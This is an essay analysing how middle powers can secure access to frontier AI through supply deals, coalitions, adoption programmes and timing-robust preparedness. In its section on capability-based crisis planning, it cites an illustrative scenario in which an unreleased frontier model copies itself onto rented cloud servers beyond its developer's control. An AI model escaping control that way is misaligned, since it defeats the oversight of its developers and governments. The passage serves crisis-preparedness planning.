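Countries also have some leverage as customers. The US government wants allies to adopt American AI before China can offer a credible alternative. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation report that Leicht wrote with three colleagues, urges it to support that adoption with diplomacy and finance. According to the Atlantic Council, the American AI Export Program already promises loans and a place for partner countries' own AI companies alongside American technology. A buyer's leverage is limited,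 however, because a country that closes its market also loses the AI it wants.

Land and electricity may be the easiest things to trade. Under what Leicht calls "compute-for-access", a country helps an American developer open a large data centre quickly, and in return the developer guarantees "access parity", meaning that any model on sale to the American public also goes on sale in the host country. Developers are short of computing power for inference, and they may also want to spread their data centres across several countries, partly in case of a political backlash at home. Speed matters most. A big data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months, so Leicht thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good chance of a deal.

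The cost to the host country depends on who buys the chips. A gigawatt of chips and buildings costs roughly $50 billion at the prices in Leicht's plan for a middle-power laboratory. He sees a realistic chance that the American companies would pay for it. The host would then contribute land, permits and a grid connection, and would have to explain to its voters why a foreign company's data centre should get them first.

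### What the agreements guarantee

Real agreements so far promise much less. On 1 April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) published its memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, which the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed that day. Its main provisions are these:

- **Access.** Anthropic "intends to take steps" to benefit local industry and researchers through access to its infrastructure. The text guarantees no model, quantity, price or release date.
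- **Safety.** Anthropic and Australian bodies, including the country's AI Safety Institute, are to exchange technical knowledge about new capabilities and risks.
- **Infrastructure.** The two sides are to forecast what frontier AI will need in the region. Anthropic will follow Australia's published expectations for data centres.
- **Public services.** They will explore how the civil service could use Anthropic's models.
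- **Duration.** The text sets no term and commits neither side to any future arrangement.
- **Legal force.** The signatories did not intend the document to have legal effect.
- **Intervention by Washington.** The text has no provision for it.

When Anthropic suspended two models for all users in June, Australia had no rights under the memorandum that it could invoke. It had given up very little in return. It promised Anthropic no advantage in procurement or regulation and remained free to sign similar documents with other companies. That makes the memorandum a sensible way to get to know a supplier, but ministers may treat it as secure supply, and it would then give them the same false comfort as a weak national champion. Newer deals are no firmer. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement with Chile, which covers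 training for civil servants and help for start-ups, is also non-binding and sets no investment.

Microsoft has made the clearest public promise about government intervention. If any government ordered the company to stop its cloud operations in Europe, it would contest the order by every legal means, including in court, and it describes this commitment as legally binding. If it were losing, European partners could use code that it stores in Switzerland, according to Fortune. Even so, a court case could take months, and Microsoft would have to obey if it lost. The stored code might keep ordinary software running, but a frontier model also needs its trained parameters and many chips.

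Access parity would be a stronger guarantee, but Leicht knew of no agreement that included it when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in June 2026. That month's suspension of Anthropic's Fable model would not have breached a parity clause, because Americans lost access along with everyone else. The clause is meant for cases where American companies can buy a model and foreign ones can't. Leicht argued that security worries would rarely be severe in such cases, because Washington would be unlikely to let the whole American market use something very dangerous.

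A week later, OpenAI confined the limited release of a new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). This complicated his argument, because parity would cover a general sale but not a secret government programme, and the release was neither. Negotiators would have to write such limited releases into the clause explicitly. They would also have to deal with the White House, which by July was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

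Leicht expects security to count for more than data centres in getting access to restricted models. Companies and agencies in the importing country would have to meet American standards on cyber defence and ties to China. The EU's experience with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model with strong hacking abilities, shows how slow this can be. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access in September 2026, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). In the meantime, the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Having a second supplier helped, even though it was also American. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since approved partners could buy Mythos at a published price of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words)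 and $125 per million output tokens, according to The Next Web.

### Four strategies and a coalition

Chatham House groups a middle power's options into four approaches but does not estimate what they would cost. Brookings proposes a coalition built around Europe, Japan and South Korea. Its members would share the expensive parts of AI while each kept control of its own applications.

| Strategy | What the country commits | What it costs | Main danger |
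|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise, like the Netherlands or Taiwan | Investment in one or two niches, and screening of foreign takeovers | Large investment, with no figure | The niche loses its value, or a foreign company buys it |
| Align, like the United Arab Emirates | Loyalty to one superpower's technology and, often, its standards | Less building at home, but less freedom and no access to the rival bloc's technology | The superpower changes its priorities |
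| Share, like the EU | Money and some control, pooled with other countries | A share of joint projects, with no figure | Members compete or fail to agree |
| Hedge, like Japan | Skilled staff, and purchasing rules that require systems to work together | More complexity and higher integration costs | All the suppliers become suspicious, or the country slides into dependence on one |
| Brookings' coalition | A fixed share of public purchasing in chosen fields, plus joint computing and training | Several hundred billion dollars over several years | Washington retaliates, or members quarrel over who gets what |

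Leicht's programme combines three of these: aligning with the United States, hedging among American suppliers, and using industrial specialities to get better terms. He and Chatham House disagree about how much a well-placed ally can obtain. Chatham House credits the Emirates with winning substantial concessions through their money, energy and location. Leicht thinks they were in no position to ask for much, since they struggled even to persuade Washington to allow the chip exports.

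Brookings relies more on public purchasing than on new subsidies. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases. One per cent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Companies could borrow against firm orders, as Airbus did, and would get working data from early customers. Governments would commit a set share of their purchases in fields such as defence, telecommunications and robotics, and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. World trade rules restrict this kind of preference, but Brookings wants governments to make full use of the security exceptions. Members would get access to shared facilities in return for their contributions, and large decisions would need a supermajority.

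Binding purchases are also very close to the protection that Leicht warns against. If a hospital has to buy a worse system, part of the harm falls on its patients and doesn't appear in any AI budget. Brookings would limit the obligation to critical services, where who controls a system matters more than whether it is the most capable one available. That is convincing for power grid controls but much less so for office software. Suppliers would constantly push to widen the limit, because each would want its own product to count as critical.

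### Does leverage invite retaliation?

The United States has more ways to hurt its allies than they have to hurt it, and it can put pressure on them over issues other than AI. Britain learned this from its Technology Prosperity Deal with Washington, which was to include data centres. Leicht recalls that American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. OpenAI later backed away from its part of the plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

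Even a defensive coalition could offend Washington. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains. The draft tells countries that joining the alliance is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with Washington's expectations. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the draft does not name China, and its wording could also cover a club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

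Leicht's answer is to give American companies a reason to defend the importer. A developer that depends on a data centre in Britain, and has promised parity in return, would ask Washington for an exemption before it broke its contract. He also prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, which can reopen them over an unrelated dispute. In the interview, Reed objected that developers would be powerless if Washington was determined to cut a country off. Leicht largely accepts this for the most dangerous models. In other cases, he thinks an exemption for a trusted ally is a small favour, and it may be enough that someone involved in the discussions has a reason to ask for it.

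Brookings opposes any use of lithography machines or memory chips to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation the coalition is meant to avoid. It wants the dependence to be visible so that both sides have a reason for restraint. It still expects a reaction, perhaps conditions on chip exports, stricter terms in cloud contracts or tariffs on semiconductors. It advises members to prepare by building chip reserves and using software they can move between suppliers.

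The US government may not worry much about depending on ASML's machines if nobody is willing to withhold them. But an explicit threat to do so would invite retaliation and put ASML's sales at risk before it secured access to any model. Offering a data centre site is much less risky, since the American developer benefits and the US government has little to punish. It also secures less in return, because the developer can only promise to sell what the US government allows.

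## The case for adopting existing AI first

A country can secure the best AI models and still gain little from them if, for example, its hospitals keep records that software can't read and its factories don't change how they work. Leicht told Reed that most countries without frontier developers are heading for a similar outcome, with all of the risks of AI and few of the benefits.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to work on adoption first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform economies, but over decades, because people and institutions change slowly. If they are right, a government that spends hundreds of billions on AGI is speeding up AI development, the only part of the process that is already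 fast.

### Why use lags behind invention

In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes four stages between a new AI method and its full effect on the economy, each with its own causes of delay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, and know-how that nobody has written down |
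| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Users have to learn what the tool does well |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Law, liability and the way organisations divide up work |

Electricity took decades to raise productivity because factories that switched to electric motors and changed nothing else saved very little. The gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew the right layout in advance, so each industry had to find it by experiment, and a better motor would not have helped much.

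Self-driving cars were delayed while developers were still trying to make them reliable. The cars improve through practice, as did AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within hours. But the cars' developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed, and the process took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the work.

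*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) also questions the usual evidence that AI is spreading faster than older technologies. It reports that ChatGPT, after its quick start, apparently took about a year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 per cent for personal computers after three. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and generative AI accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours, including those of people who did not use it. These figures predate the AI agents of 2026 and are surely too low now, but hours of use are still a better measure than the number of people who have tried a product.

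Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest claim is that economic effects would be gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Whether a new model is disappointing or impressive is therefore not evidence for or against their view.

### What changed in 2026

The 2025 essay rejected a sudden leap to superintelligence and said little about AI automating AI research. The guide explained that the essay left the subject out because an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. A footnote conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

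By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had moved this question to the top of their agenda. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announce a research organisation called STABL, whose first task is to measure progress towards such self-improvement. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which is wise because such a result can go out of date within months.

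Kapoor and colleagues still claim that human and organisational change sets the pace, and they use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years. People who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases tend to ignore this, while doubters tend only to point it out. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for example by allowing more testing in computer simulations. A health ministry that took this advice would put money and political effort into its drug regulator before paying for a laboratory to train models.

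Resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and recover, has the same priority. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but think these need serious reform, so they ask more of governments in the 2026 version than in the first essay. In 2025 they treated slow adoption largely as a reason for calm, but a year later they treat it as a set of problems to work on.

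### Why the gains come late

Economists call steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) gives the standard definition, which is that such technologies are pervasive, improve over time and lead to complementary innovation. The need for complementary innovation explains much of the delay before they raise productivity. A company that buys AI also has to clean up its data, retrain its staff and reorganise its work, which can cost far more than the AI.

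Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their normal jobs for two years to reorganise its work. Output falls by 10 per cent while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10 per cent. The ten employees are building something valuable, but the statistics record little beyond their wages. If output later rises to 15 per cent above its old level, the jump in productivity seems to have no cause. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like the letter J.

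The hidden investment can be very large. In a 2018 working paper with the same title, the three economists recalculated total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. Once they counted intangible investment linked to research, software and computers, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official measure. Most of the continuing effect came from software. The effect of AI was still small, though growing.

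A finance ministry that reviews an adoption programme after two years may therefore see it at the bottom of the J-curve and cancel it. The delay is also a reason to start early. If reorganising a health service takes ten years, a government that waits for AGI before it begins will not finish until ten years after AGI arrives. The argument against betting early on frontier models also supports spending early on the institutions that would use them.

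### Where the next billion should go

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for training, digitised records, open government data and a reliable electricity grid, because these become more valuable as automation spreads. Private companies underinvest in them because much of the benefit goes to others. Clear rules can also help, and they are cheap. After American regulators settled the rules for small drones in 2016, registrations and commercial uses grew rapidly.

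*AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a study of European firms published by the Bank for International Settlements, found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent on average in the short run. The estimate accounts for the possibility that better firms adopt AI sooner. Employment did not change, and wages rose. The productivity gains came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software for each worker, and were larger in firms that also invested in software, data or training.

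At the prices in Leicht's plan, a billion dollars buys 10,000 to 11,000 installed chips. Suppose the same money went to an adoption programme instead, and that a worker produces $75,000 of value a year, so that a 4 per cent gain is worth $3,000. The programme would recover its cost in one year if it brought AI to firms with about 333,000 workers. That sounds achievable for a large country, but the calculation leaves out what firms have to spend on extra equipment and software, and it assumes that none of them would have adopted AI without help. If half would have, the programme has to reach twice as many workers.

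The study measured how adoption affects a firm, not how many firms a subsidy can persuade to adopt. Medium and large firms got most of the gains. The study recommends targeted support for smaller firms, which makes sense if they gain less because they lack data and trained staff, but the support would be wasted if the reason is that they have fewer tasks worth automating. A government could learn which is true by running a modest programme, with some applicants chosen by lottery, before committing the full billion.

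Governments can also waste money on adoption. New York City released a chatbot for businesses, evidently without enough testing, and it told them to break the law. Staff training can quickly become outdated if it teaches the quirks of one product. But digitised land records will probably stay useful through several generations of models.

Governments may still find it easier to buy chips than to carry out reforms. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI (McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern, 2026), reports that Canada has announced a £1.1 billion strategy for domestic computing. It describes Canadian AI research as world-class but says that both Canada and Britain have often struggled to turn such advantages into practical use. More chips could help if companies are short of computing power, but they won't do much for a hospital that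 has no one to install the software.

### The race middle powers could win

McDonald and colleagues argue that middle powers should leave building ever larger models to the United States and China, and compete on how well they use AI. They say a model close to the best is good enough for factories, hospitals and shipping if organisations integrate it properly into their work. They make an exception for some military uses, where a small advantage in speed can matter.

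They propose a partnership between Britain and Canada, with allies in Europe and Asia joining later. The two countries would fund military AI projects that are ready for use, test systems together in realistic exercises and exchange specialists. They would also buy AI jointly and recognise the same standards. Shared standards have the clearest economic logic, because a start-up that passed one set of tests could sell in both countries and, with a larger market, would have less reason to move to San Francisco. Canada would also copy Britain's higher civil-service pay for AI specialists. The plan has no budget, and it sets no adoption target, so nobody could tell after five years whether it had worked.

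A more demanding version comes from Leicht himself. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, say the race still open to middle powers is to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. They do not settle for models near the front. In the summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, they set out four questions that a country has to answer:

- Which contracts and technical arrangements can guarantee lasting access to imported models?
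- How can the public sector change enough to use them?
- Which bottleneck in the AI economy could the country occupy to protect its income?
- How can it support its citizens when income moves from wages to capital, and from its own economy to the countries that build AI?

The simple case for adoption overlooks that a country can produce more and still keep little of the gain. If AI raises a firm's output by 4 per cent and a foreign developer charges the equivalent of 3 per cent for it, most of the benefit goes abroad. Competition among developers would hold the price down, as would good open-weight models. A country that also makes something the AI economy needs, such as industrial robots, would earn income to help offset the fees. In SUERF's *Europe's position in the global AI landscape*, economists at the European Investment Bank describe the EU as heavily reliant on imported technology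 but well placed to benefit from the spread of AI, partly because of its strong industrial base.

Leicht and Ball expect that the countries that fail will fail in familiar ways, through half measures, closed borders and "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives".

### Does adoption deepen dependence?

Adopting AI without securing supply probably leaves a middle power more exposed to losing access than anything else it might do with AI. A tax office that reorganises its work around a hosted model can't return to its old methods if the supplier cuts it off, just as a factory rebuilt around electric motors could not return to steam when the power failed. The more thoroughly the office has reorganised, the worse the problem is.

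Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They cite this as a reason to prepare for misuse, but a middle power that puts adoption first relies on the same prediction. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the prediction can fail, at least temporarily and for the newest models.

Supporters of adoption can answer that most of the spending is not tied to any supplier. Clean records, trained staff and well-designed procedures work with many models. If McDonald and colleagues are right that a model near the frontier is enough, an organisation could also keep a downloaded model as a backup. In the European study, firms that adopted AI kept their staff in the short run, so many presumably still have people who can do the work without it. That protection will weaken as those people retire or change jobs.

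Refusing to adopt AI also means losing its benefits. As an invented example, suppose AI raises output by 4 per cent in a normal year, but a year-long cut-off would push output 12 per cent below what it would have been if the country had never adopted AI. Adoption would still raise output on average if such cut-offs happened in fewer than one year in four. This calculation leaves out what a supplier's government could extract by threatening a cut-off without imposing one. Average output is also a poor guide for a power grid or an intensive-care ward, where a day-long failure could kill people.

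### When AI does the adopting

Unlike motors, which could not redesign a factory, AI agents can help companies adopt AI by writing the software that connects a model to company records, reading manuals and helping to train staff. If they become good enough at this, the long delays in adopting past technologies may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six claims, the first of which is that advanced AI will spread slowly. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

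One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports both sides. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. The 2025 guide presents this as evidence of slow adoption. But use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. That single product change removed the obstacle without requiring users to learn anything.

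Switching models inside an app is much easier than reorganising a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the serious obstacles lie outside the technology. A drug trial has to follow patients long enough to detect side effects, however capable the AI that designed the drug. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from not modernising it is obvious. In law, AI can help both sides of a dispute produce more documents without getting either side a better result.

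These replies are strongest where change needs new laws or the agreement of many organisations, and weaker for work that one company can reorganise on its own, such as software development, product design or accounting. Adoption could therefore be quick in private firms and slow in public services. Reforming public services would then matter even more, but it would be harder to justify being relaxed about access to frontier AI, because foreign competitors with better models could pull ahead within a few years.

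Kapoor and Narayanan admit in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers can use AI without having to reform anything first, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They propose using AI to help these organizations find and fix their weaknesses before attackers find them. That requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and someone to warn thousands of local bodies in time, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American federal government is not known for doing these things well. A middle power with a more capable civil service might do better, but one without it would have to start by hiring people, since buying new systems achieves little until someone can run them.

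## The case for spending first on what is useful whenever AGI comes

A civil servant who knows how to test an AI model is useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but a data centre built for 2030 may not be useful if AGI arrives much later. Some analysts conclude that a government can act without settling when AGI will arrive, by first funding what it would want on any date and deciding on the rest when it knows more. Sarma and colleagues point out in their RAND review of AGI forecasts that defence ministries already work this way. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

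### Is it worse to prepare too little?

A common argument for acting early is that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government isn't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, regulators may have to improvise, and better-organised countries may pull ahead. If the government prepares in the 2020s and the technology arrives only in 2050, it will have hired experts, learned to evaluate models and started tracking progress earlier than it had to, but it can keep using the staff, skills and data.

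Sarma and colleagues present both this argument and the case against it. Money and staff assigned to a speculative danger are not available for present problems. Rules written too early may also favour large companies over start-ups, discourage the release of open models, or stop people from using today's AI for defence. Nobody can count the innovations that researchers never attempted, so these harms are easy to overlook beside a vivid catastrophe.

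The argument also sets no limit on spending. To take invented figures, a 1 per cent chance of averting a €10 trillion loss would justify spending €100 billion, and anyone who wanted to spend €200 billion would only have to assume a loss twice as large. The relevant probability is the chance that the spending averts the loss, which can be much smaller than the chance that AGI arrives. A public data centre, for instance, does little to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

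The comparison looks so lopsided partly because it weighs a disaster against a few cheap, durable purchases. If the government had spent $500 billion on Leicht's frontier laboratory, being 20 years early would also be a disaster. Sarma and colleagues accept the argument only for building the means to evaluate dangerous capabilities. They think a government loses far less by doing this too early than too late. More generally, they recommend looking for actions that have value in every plausible future. This avoids the dispute about whether acting too late is worse than acting too early, provided such actions are enough.

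### Sorting policies by how much they depend on a date

Sarma and colleagues list four government investments that are worthwhile in every scenario: deep technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what those systems can do, and forums for international coordination. None of them depends on a particular technical design, so they would keep their value even if a new kind of AI replaced today's.

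They are also cheap. The EU AI Office has €46 million in funding and Britain's AI Security Institute has £100 million, according to RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI*. Up to €10 billion in public money is on offer for the EU's gigafactories, more than 200 times the AI Office's funding.

Other policies make sense only if AGI arrives within a certain period. Strict near-term safety requirements depend on powerful AI being close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it being further off. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their assumptions about timing openly and revisit them as evidence comes in. They also propose a different timing rule for each policy area.

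| Policy area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a system demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if it is not yet on sale | A model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Research, skills and infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Programmes take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
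| Jobs and welfare | When employment, wages or productivity visibly change | Officials can measure these effects and fit the response to them |

Under the rule for jobs, a government still has to build support systems before the damage appears, because parliaments need years to reform unemployment insurance, expand retraining and create benefits that workers can take from one employer to the next. The government can then wait for evidence before using these systems at full scale. If AI automated a large share of office work at once, retraining might not help much, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

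A bigger problem with the rule for research and infrastructure is that it doesn't settle how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues include computing infrastructure in the rule because computing sites take a long time to procure and build. Steady spending does protect a country from swinging between panic and neglect. But a government could spend €1 billion or €100 billion a year "continuously", and it can't choose between those sums without a view about how soon it will need the data centres.

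The four investments suit every scenario, but many of these preparations will not be ready in time if the laboratory leaders who expect AGI within one to four years are right. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that governments should begin immediately with whatever they can finish quickly.

In *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, applies similar reasoning to a longer list of twenty policy options for Europe. It considers them against five possible paths for AI: progress stalls, AI systems automate their own improvement, a few companies dominate the market, the United States and China enter an arms race, or countries cooperate. The think tank warns that a government betting heavily on one path will be unprepared for the rest.

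### A plan before the money

The same think tank worked with RAND Europe on the report by Negele and colleagues. Their main recommendation is that Europe plan before it commits large sums. They want the president of the European Commission to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally within six months. It would examine how Europe can benefit from AGI without losing its sovereignty, how its institutions can cope with rapid change, and what it can do for international stability.

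Negele and colleagues have reasons besides the fear of spending heavily on the wrong data centres. AGI would affect defence, taxation, employment and trade at the same time, so no single ministry could plan for it. Technical details could also change which policy is right. Their example is that developers once relied on ever larger training runs and now put more computing into running models.

The lead author would need technical credibility, very high political standing and protection from political and industry pressure. A small team would support this person, with salaries that might be several times the normal EU scale. Negele and colleagues also want the team to include specialists who currently work at frontier AI companies, which would make it harder to protect the lead author from industry pressure.

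An obvious objection is that this is just a respectable form of delay. Their model for an AGI report is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, and by a count they cite, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations (11 per cent) a year later. They reply that the stakes are too high to act without a plan, and that Draghi's report still changed how Europeans discuss and measure competitiveness. An AGI report could likewise give leaders political cover for unpopular decisions.

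The count is somewhat harsh, since it ignores partial progress and a year is a short time in EU lawmaking. But while the reply is a reason for Europe to think before it acts, it gives much less reason to expect Europe to act afterwards. Budget and tax measures need the agreement of every member state. Negele and colleagues note that Hungary's veto delayed an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine, and the proposals in another report would leave that veto in place.

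Delay also costs money. Leicht estimates that postponing his $500 billion project by six months would add about $100 billion to its cost. On those figures, planning first is cheaper on average if the plan has more than a one-in-six chance of rightly persuading Europe not to build. One in six is a low threshold, given how many of his premises are disputed. The calculation also assumes that Europe would otherwise launch the project immediately, which nobody expects.

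### What the Commission did

As of early December 2026, the European Commission did not appear to have asked for an AGI Preparedness Report. But in June it appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish businessman, as special envoy and asked him for a report on industrial AI. His brief covers data centres, supercomputers and the supply of chips, according to the Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*.

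Snabe was due to report in March 2027 but decided that AI was moving too fast to wait. He delivered a "blueprint" on 30 November, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). That was just under six months after his appointment, so the timetable Negele and colleagues proposed is at least feasible. According to CDE Almería's *La presidenta von der Leyen recibe el plan maestro* (2026), the blueprint contains ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months, and the Commission will review progress in March 2027. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes the blueprint as a non-binding roadmap.

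It is mainly about getting AI into hospitals, factories and farms, which is closer to the case for adoption than to a plan for AGI. Snabe, who wrote it, is also less independent than Negele and colleagues wanted, because he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a large stake in the AI market. In June, four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke his appointment (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI envoy appointment*).

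*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which came from outside the EU institutions, is closer to the proposed report. A group of experts wrote it between May and September, with no commission or funding from any government, company or EU body. Its backers include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*). The strategy covers economic strength, protection from AI-enabled shocks and public institutions. It is not the integrated plan that Negele and colleagues had in mind, because it leaves out military AI and how to support adoption. No government has to respond to it.

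Snabe and the independent experts both want Europe to raise its share of the world's AI computing capacity from less than 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030. Because the target is a share, its cost depends on what everyone else builds. If world capacity quadrupled by 2030, Europe's would have to grow at least twelvefold. If American companies built far too much, Europe would have to do the same to meet the target. The target may be justified, but it carries an obvious risk of premature investment.

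It is also unclear what the computing would be used for. In her annual address in September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe could get the most value from frontier AI without developing it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions*, call this a major shift from 2025. The shift points towards capacity for running models rather than giant training clusters.

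### Deciding in advance when to think again

A government that puts off its largest decisions needs to know when to revisit them. A reassessment trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that obliges it to review its plan. Sarma and colleagues give two examples, AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Either event would undermine a plan that assumed AGI was decades away. Negele and colleagues ask whether month-long autonomous tasks, widespread disruption of the labour market or a credible demonstration of catastrophic misuse should switch the EU to faster decision-making.

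Sarma and colleagues advise against attaching an automatic response to each trigger. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would rather officials followed several indicators together, including performance on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research and the effect of AI on productivity.

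Their own examples of triggers leave a lot of room for argument. For the first, someone has to decide whether an AI that finishes a three-week project half the time has met it, and who picks the project. For the second, the laboratories have most of the data, and competition gives them a reason not to share it. A trigger based on a published test may not stay useful for long, since AI often masters the leading tests within two years of their release.

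Non-binding indicators have a different weakness, which is that a busy government can ignore them. A compromise would be to make the review automatic but leave the response open. For example, a named minister might have to publish a decision within 60 days of the event, even if the decision was to change nothing.

Nearly all of these examples are reasons to speed up, but a government worried about investing too early also needs triggers for slowing down. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether more expensive training runs still produce more capable models. If they stop, that would be a good time to review an unfinished data centre programme.

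### Starting from what the state must be able to do

Planners can also set forecasts aside and ask what a government would have to do in a crisis. Defence and homeland security departments already use this approach, called capability-based planning, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. The paper cites Britain's experience as a warning against preparing for the most likely threat. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the plans did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

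Mengesha and colleagues begin with a varied set of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they choose three either-or features, such as whether the harm is intended, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. Then they list 65 things a government might have to do, each consisting of an action and a target.

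In one of the paper's scenarios, an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and the government might have to cut it off. Someone rating the government's ability to do this answers three yes-or-no questions and gives two scores from one to three. The answers below are only illustrative.

1. **Does the scenario create a need for it?** Yes, since the model is running where its developer can't control it.
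2. **Could a competent government improvise it in time?** Probably not. Officials would have to find the right cloud company and have the legal power to order a shutdown before the model moved again.
3. **Would the response fail without it?** Probably, because nothing else would stop the model from running.
4. **How much would it change the outcome?** A great deal, if it came early enough.
5. **How much harm would it do to others?** Some, because the cloud company's other customers might lose their service.

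Once a government has rated every capability in every scenario, it can choose a decision rule that suits its goals. Under a "no-regret" rule, it counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly without doing severe harm. Under a stricter rule, it counts only those in which the capability changes the course of the crisis. In the pilot study, mobilising public institutions ranked at or near the top under the no-regret rule but met the stricter test in only 4 per cent of scenarios. Cutting off deployed AI systems met it in 32 per cent, more than any other capability. A government that wants something useful in most crises should therefore start by preparing to coordinate public institutions, while one mainly concerned with crises that only a shutdown can stop should prepare the powers to order one.

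Most of the other rules also put coordination first. If that result holds up, a government could begin with coordination before its ministers agree on how much risk to accept. The first steps cost very little. The government could decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check whether that institution knows whom to call at the AI laboratories and in allied governments.

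The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The research team rated them itself, with at most two ratings each, and does not put much weight on the ranking. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the pilot found 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so a single gap could make the response fail. If larger studies confirmed this, a government that bought only the cheap, broadly useful capabilities might have almost no protection against the worst cases.

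Mengesha and colleagues also say plainly that their method shows which capabilities a state should hold but not when to invest in them.

### Evaluators cannot make a supplier sell

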